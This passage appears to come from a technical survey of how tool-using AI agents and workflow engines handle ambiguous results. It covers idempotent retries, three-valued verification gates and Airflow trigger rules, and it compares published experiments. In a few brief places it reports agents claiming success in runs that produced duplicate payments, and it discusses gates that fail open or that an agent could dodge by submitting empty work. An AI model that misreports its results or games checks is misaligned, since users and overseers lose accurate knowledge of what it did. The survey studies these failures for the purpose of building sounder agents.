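Some unknowns come from the tools themselves, as with the timeouts, delayed updates and partly completed requests that Mansoor and colleagues describe. Others come from the agent's own software. In a test described in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a harness reported that a command with a three-second limit had timed out, but the command kept running and finished. *RECEIPT* (2026) found that a skipped action and a completed one can return the same success code, so the code alone can't confirm that the action happened. In other cases,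 the answer doesn't exist yet. *FinalityBench* (2026) gives agents a tool that reads the authoritative record of a payment, and the tool returns "unknown" until the payment has reached its final state. The agent can only get an answer by waiting, but if it waits past the shipping deadline, the customer cancels.

Checking again can also mislead an agent. Suppose it sends a payment, gets a timeout, queries the ledger and finds nothing. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) describes three situations that fit this evidence. The request may never have run, may still be running, or may have run but not yet appear in the ledger. The next table applies this analysis to the payment. An idempotency key is a label sent with a request so that the service carries out requests with that label only once.

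| Agent's next action | Request never ran | Still running | Ran, not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send again with the original key | one payment | one payment | one payment |
| Send again without it | one payment | two payments | two payments |
| Wait, or report "unresolved" | no payment | one payment | one payment |

Only the first row is right in every column. Liu and colleagues therefore accept a retry only if the original key still protects the request, or if the first attempt ended without effect in every situation that fits the evidence. The second condition is a form of supervaluation.

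### Checking again before a retry

Mansoor and colleagues' "verified tool call" is a wrapper, a layer of code between the model and its tools. It works as follows.

1. The wrapper sends the request with an idempotency key.
2. If the response is a clear success or failure, the wrapper passes it on.
3. If the response is ambiguous, the wrapper waits and then checks whether the intended effect exists. The check only reads data, so repeating it is harmless.
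4. True ends the call as a success. False makes the wrapper send the request again with the same key. Unknown makes it wait and check again.
5. When the attempts run out, the wrapper returns "failure".

The last step turns U into F, as Bochvar's assertion operator does. The wrapper doesn't pass ambiguous states to the model, so the model gets no indication that the outcome was unknown. If the plan is to pay by card when a bank transfer fails, the agent may then pay twice. The experiments allowed only one retry per operation, and with that limit a single Unknown is enough for the published algorithm to return "failure".

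Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in 300 simulated runs with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, 25 for each combination of two tasks, three fault levels and two methods. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The researchers prompted the baseline agent to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out the keys.

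| Task and fault level | Success, baseline | Success, wrapper | Duplicates, baseline | Duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The fall in duplicates is large, although the instructions made the baseline easy to beat. Mansoor and colleagues write that the reduction is significant in every setting, but by their own figures it is significant at the usual 5% level in only four of the six. The gain in task success is significant in only one, the customer task with many faults. The 100% success rates can also mislead, since a fifth of the wrapper's runs at the high fault level still contained a duplicate. The published success condition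 for the customer task covers the account's status but not the number of messages.

A separate test on the customer task compared three versions. The baseline succeeded in about 58% of runs and the full wrapper in 72%. A version that checked but never retried, stopping whenever it couldn't confirm an effect, succeeded in 80% and produced fewer duplicates than the full wrapper (20% against 28%). So stopping worked at least as well as retrying. The percentages would fit 50 runs per version, which would make the difference in success between these two versions four runs.

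*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), a much larger study, ran 25,930 simulated jobs with nine models and recorded every effect, including late ones. When the first request had gone through and only the reply was lost, the strongest models duplicated it in just 0.5% of runs, because they checked first and found it. Checking stopped working when the first request was still on its way, since the models found nothing and duplicated it in 56% of runs.

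Li also proves that checking cannot remove this risk. Suppose a payment sent without a key times out, and the request either never runs or runs an hour later. During that hour, every query gives the same result in both cases. To complete the job in the first case, the agent must eventually resend the payment. If it does so within the hour, it will also resend in the second case, and the supplier will be paid twice. Without keys, the agent needs a known limit on how late a request can run, so that it can wait until the limit has passed and the ledger has caught up, but few services publish one.

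In these tests, when every tool that changed data accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Waiting for up to an hour per job helped less, because some delays were longer than that. Automatically treating U as F worked worst. When client software retried timeouts without telling the model, the share of jobs completed exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The agents' reports were little help in finding duplicates, since agents reported success in 90% of the runs that contained one.

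### Counting only confirmed results

CGAP, the system described in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026), requires positive evidence before it counts a result as complete. A language model turns a request into a list of results to deliver, and a conventional planning program works out which tool calls are needed and in what order. After each call that should deliver a result, fixed rules and a language model check the result against the request. The model returns Supported, Contradicted or Unknown, and only Supported marks the result as complete. If the model returns Contradicted or Unknown, the goal stays open and the planner looks for a new way to reach it.

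Contradicted and Unknown therefore have the same consequence. In CGAP's planning model, the only action that can complete a requested result is another call to the same tool. Repeating a call for a weather forecast is harmless, but repeating a payment call after an inconclusive check can duplicate the payment. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge that their check runs after the call and can't undo a wrong side effect.

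CGAP scored higher than an ordinary tool-calling agent in all 15 comparisons, which covered four benchmarks and three language models. The gains ranged from 5.1 to 28.9 percentage points. To find their source, the researchers replaced or removed one component at a time, using the open model gpt-oss-20b. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points.

| Change to CGAP | ToolSandbox | ComplexFuncBench | BFCL | τ²-bench retail |
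|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model writes the plan | −16.8 | −4.4 | −10.0 | −7.9 |
| A simpler planning program writes it | −3.1 | −0.4 | +0.5 | −1.8 |
| Tool inputs need no cited source | −5.4 | −3.6 | −5.0 | −5.3 |
| No language model checks the results | −2.7 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −2.6 |

The planning program accounts for most of the improvement, although its advantage nearly disappeared on most measures with the stronger GPT-5 mini. Removing the three-way check lowered scores by 1.6 to 2.7 points, and only the ToolSandbox drop is clearly different from zero. These scores measure whether the task was completed, so they would barely reflect whether the check stops an agent from claiming a result it can't support, which is its other purpose. Because the experiment removed the whole check, it doesn't show whether treating Unknown differently from Contradicted would help.

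Other designs keep the two separate. *FinVerify* (2026), a system for checking financial claims, accepts a claim if every required check passes, rejects it if any check proves a violation, and otherwise abstains. This is the strong Kleene table for "and", with two precautions. A failure reported by a learned model counts as U instead of F, because such models make mistakes. The system also abstains when no check applies to the claim. In ordinary logic, an "and" with no parts is true, so an untested claim would pass.

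*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) also ranks a confirmed violation above open questions, but it keeps the list of open questions after a rejection so that an engineer who repairs the violation can see what still needs checking.

### Carrying on with a provisional result

A robot that stopped at every unclear image would seldom finish its work. *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a control system for simulated household robots that can continue without treating an unclear result as a success or failure. After each movement or manipulation, a vision-language model compares images from before and after the action and returns success, failure or ambiguity. If the result is ambiguous, the system leaves the action's effect unconfirmed and may look again.

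The system limits how often the robot may look again or retry. When the robot reaches the limit, some procedures end the job, while others let it continue on a "temporary planning assumption". The system can't assume success after seeing a failure, and later evidence can overturn any assumption. It stores these assumptions apart from its verified facts and never uses one to mark an item on the task list as complete. For example, if the cabinet door hides a mug that the robot has just put down, the robot may move on to the next object, but the mug stays on the list until the robot sees it in place. De Kleer's assumption labels serve a similar purpose, but they are attached to every result that depends on the assumption.

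The whole system raised task success by 11.1 to 28.6 percentage points across two language models and two simulators. Wei and colleagues then removed parts of it in turn, using the model Qwen3.8-27B. The table gives the success rates in the BEHAVIOR simulator.

| Version | All tasks | Tasks with failures to repair | Routine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 43.3% | 65.4% | 36.0% |
| Without checks and recovery | 30.0% | 21.5% | 38.0% |
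| Without limits on looking and retrying | 25.7% | 38.5% | 22.0% |

Checking helps when something has gone wrong but does slight harm when nothing has. Without the limits (last row), the robots kept exploring and confirming until they ran out of steps, and did worse than robots with no checks. A gate that looks again after every U therefore needs a maximum number of looks and a rule for what to do once it reaches that maximum. Removing the limits was again the most harmful change in the second simulator, ProcTHOR. None of the tests isolates the temporary assumptions, so their contribution is unknown. The full system makes about 3.7 times as many model calls as direct execution.

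Continuing after an uncertain step is safer when mistakes are easy to undo. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes software that uses this distinction to decide when to review work. A cheap model goes ahead with searches and lookups, and a stronger model reviews the work before any action that changes something. If a lookup was wrong, the agent only has to discard the work built on it.

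A system that flags a doubtful result also has to give the agent ways to respond. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) studied results that arrive in the normal format but can't be right, such as a negative price. Its monitor passes the result to the agent with a notice that names the problem and lists tools that might fix it. The agent may ignore the notice. Across four models, this raised the share of completed tasks on one benchmark from 10.9% to 28.1%. The same notice without the list of tools produced no gain. Panthi and Abdelfattah planted the failures themselves, and the monitor caught only 46% of those outside the patterns it had learned.

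### Checks that skip steps or break down

*As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that returns pass, fail or skip. The agent's model writes up to five actions at once and predicts the result of each, such as "The oven is now closed". After each action, the checker compares the prediction with what happened. If they match, the next action runs; if they don't, the program discards the rest of the batch and asks the model for new actions. Evaluation in McCarthy's logic similarly stops at the first part that isn't true.

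Skip means the program doesn't check the action. It applies to actions that only gather information, such as opening a drawer to look inside, because nobody can predict what they will find. The program skipped the check for about 60% of all actions. This is less risky because the program then discards any later action in the batch that isn't also a search for information.

The checker can't return "unknown" when it can't interpret the evidence. For text, it calculates how similar the prediction and the result are, and anything above a threshold passes. For images, a vision-language model decides. Zhu and colleagues compared that model's decisions with 300 human labels and found that it was right in 82% of cases overall, but less often in the harder ones. When an action had failed and left everything unchanged, it was right in 202 of 232 cases (87%). When an action had changed something and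 the model had to judge whether it was the intended change, it was right in 44 of 68 (65%). A checker that could answer "unknown" might have withheld judgment on some of the 24 it got wrong.

Even so, the agent scored 67.8 out of 100 on the household benchmark those cases came from, compared with 66.9 for an agent that chose one action at a time and 56.6 for one that ran its batches unchecked. Across three benchmarks, it used 29% to 35% fewer tokens, weighted by price, than the one-at-a-time agent. A false alarm only means generating a new batch, and a missed failure often shows up at the next step. Neither fact helps when an action is irreversible, and Zhu and colleagues note that their method can't undo such actions.

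In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, the check returned "unknown" when the program NuSMV couldn't read the language model's translation of the plan. This happened to 7% of plans with GPT-5 and 35% with GPT-4o. Such a result isn't evidence about the plan itself, so the remedy is to translate the plan again.

When the formal check returned a verdict, it was right 95.9% of the time with GPT-5 and 52.1% with GPT-4o. Counting every unknown as wrong would lower those figures to 89.3% and 34.0%, while counting every unknown as right would raise them to 96.2% and 68.7%. Even the higher figures are below the 99.6% and 80.4% that the same models achieved on this test when simply asked whether the plan was valid.

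The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) block tool calls that violate a company's policies, but if a gate's own code crashes, the call goes through. The developers chose this behavior, called failing open, so that faulty gates wouldn't block legitimate work. A gate that fails closed blocks the call instead. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) adds a third label, "unevaluated", so that a crashed check counts neither for nor against the agent in the statistics, but somebody still has to decide whether the action may run.

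The opposite error is to accept "unknown" too readily. *Bounded Loops* (2026) lets a gate report that it can't judge only if it was called incorrectly or its own reference files are missing. The gate must still give a real verdict on an empty file, because otherwise an agent could avoid rejection by handing in nothing.

### A separate rule for each task

Designers of workflow engines faced these choices before language-model agents existed. Apache Airflow, a widely used open-source program, runs tasks in an order set by their dependencies. A task can succeed, fail or be skipped, and each later task has a trigger rule that determines when it may start. Airflow lets the designer choose from several rules for each task, whereas in a behaviour tree the type of node fixes the rule for everything below it.

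| Trigger rule | The task runs when | Effect of a skipped parent |
|---|---|---|
| all_success (the default) | every parent task has succeeded | the task is skipped too |
| none_failed | every parent has succeeded or been skipped | none |
| none_failed_min_one_success | as above, and at least one has succeeded | none, unless all were skipped |
| one_success | at least one parent has succeeded | none, if another succeeds |
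| all_done | every parent has finished, whatever the result | none |

Under the default rule, a skip spreads down the chain like an infectious value. "one_success" corresponds to the strong Kleene "or" and suits the two exchange-rate sources, because the next task can start as soon as either source returns a rate. "none_failed" ignores skipped tasks, which is the "irrelevant" reading of U. This makes sense when a skip means the workflow took another branch, but it is dangerous when nobody ran a check.

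Airflow has no state for a task that may or may not have worked. If a task exceeds its time limit, Airflow marks it as failed, which turns this U into F before any trigger rule applies. If the designer has allowed retries, Airflow runs the task again, so the designer has to make repeated runs harmless.

Trigger rules can also hide a failure. Airflow sets a run's status from its final tasks, the ones that no other task depends on. Suppose the only final task deletes temporary files and has the rule "all_done". It runs even if an earlier task failed, and if it succeeds, Airflow marks the run as a success. This is the last-link rule in practice, and a designer can avoid the problem by adding a final task that fails whenever any other task does.

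### What each choice costs

We can sort the systems by what finally happens to a U. The middle column names the closest rule, though few developers describe their systems in these terms.

| System | Closest rule for U | Work it blocks or repeats | Errors it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansoor and colleagues' wrapper | Look again, then treat U as F | Reports completed actions as failed | A second payment through a fallback |
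| CGAP | Assertion operator on each result | Repeats calls that may have worked | Results its checker wrongly supports |
| *FinVerify* | Strong Kleene "and" | Holds true claims it can't check | Claims that pass a faulty check |
| Wei and colleagues' robots | Keep U and continue provisionally | Spends steps on looking again | Actions based on a wrong assumption |
| Zhu and colleagues' checker | McCarthy, with some steps skipped | Discards good actions after a false alarm | Failures it mistakes for success |
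| *Reason Less, Verify More* | Treat a crashed gate as T | None | Violations the gate would have caught |
| Airflow's default | Infectious for skipped tasks | Skips everything downstream | A timed-out task run twice |

The plan-verification study isn't in the table because it has no gate. It leaves "unknown" results out of the score. This doesn't block anything, but it makes the checker look more useful than it is.

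None of these studies runs the same plans under two propagation rules. Each compares a complete system with a weaker one, so the effect of the rule can't be separated from the effects of better planning, extra model calls or safer retries. Li's experiment, with fifteen ways of recovering from a fault, comes closest, but it covers how to handle one doubtful request, not how that request should affect the verdict on the other steps.

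A direct comparison would keep the agent, the checks and the faults the same and change only the gate. The researcher could use a simulator like Li's, pause each run when a check returns U, and continue copies of it under different rules. One copy would stop, one would proceed, one would repeat the check a fixed number of times, and one would proceed provisionally until the next irreversible action. Other copies would use the weak Kleene tables, the strong tables or dependency labels to decide which later steps to hold back. Half the plans should have a confirmed fallback, and half should have later steps that don't use the doubtful result, because the rules lead to different actions in those plans. The doubtful step's hidden outcome should also vary, with some requests lost, some completed and some still on their way.

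Final success would be a poor measure for this experiment. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that followed an unchecked plan. With GPT-5.4 on one benchmark, these agents completed 94% of tasks, but only 47% of their runs were free of invalid tool calls. Checking the plan first raised the share of runs without invalid calls to 94%. Counting only duplicates would also be a poor measure. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, two versions of a prompt both led to zero duplicates, but the agent safely completed 39 of 40 jobs with one and only 22 with the other, leaving the remaining 18 unresolved. The researcher should therefore report separate results for duplicates, omissions, completed jobs, delay, false reports to the user and the cost of extra checks.

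The experiment would also have to be larger than most of those above. It would need about 435 independent runs per rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in duplicates from 10% to 5%. Mansoor and colleagues had 25 runs in each condition, which was enough to expose reckless retries but too few to tell two sensible gates apart.
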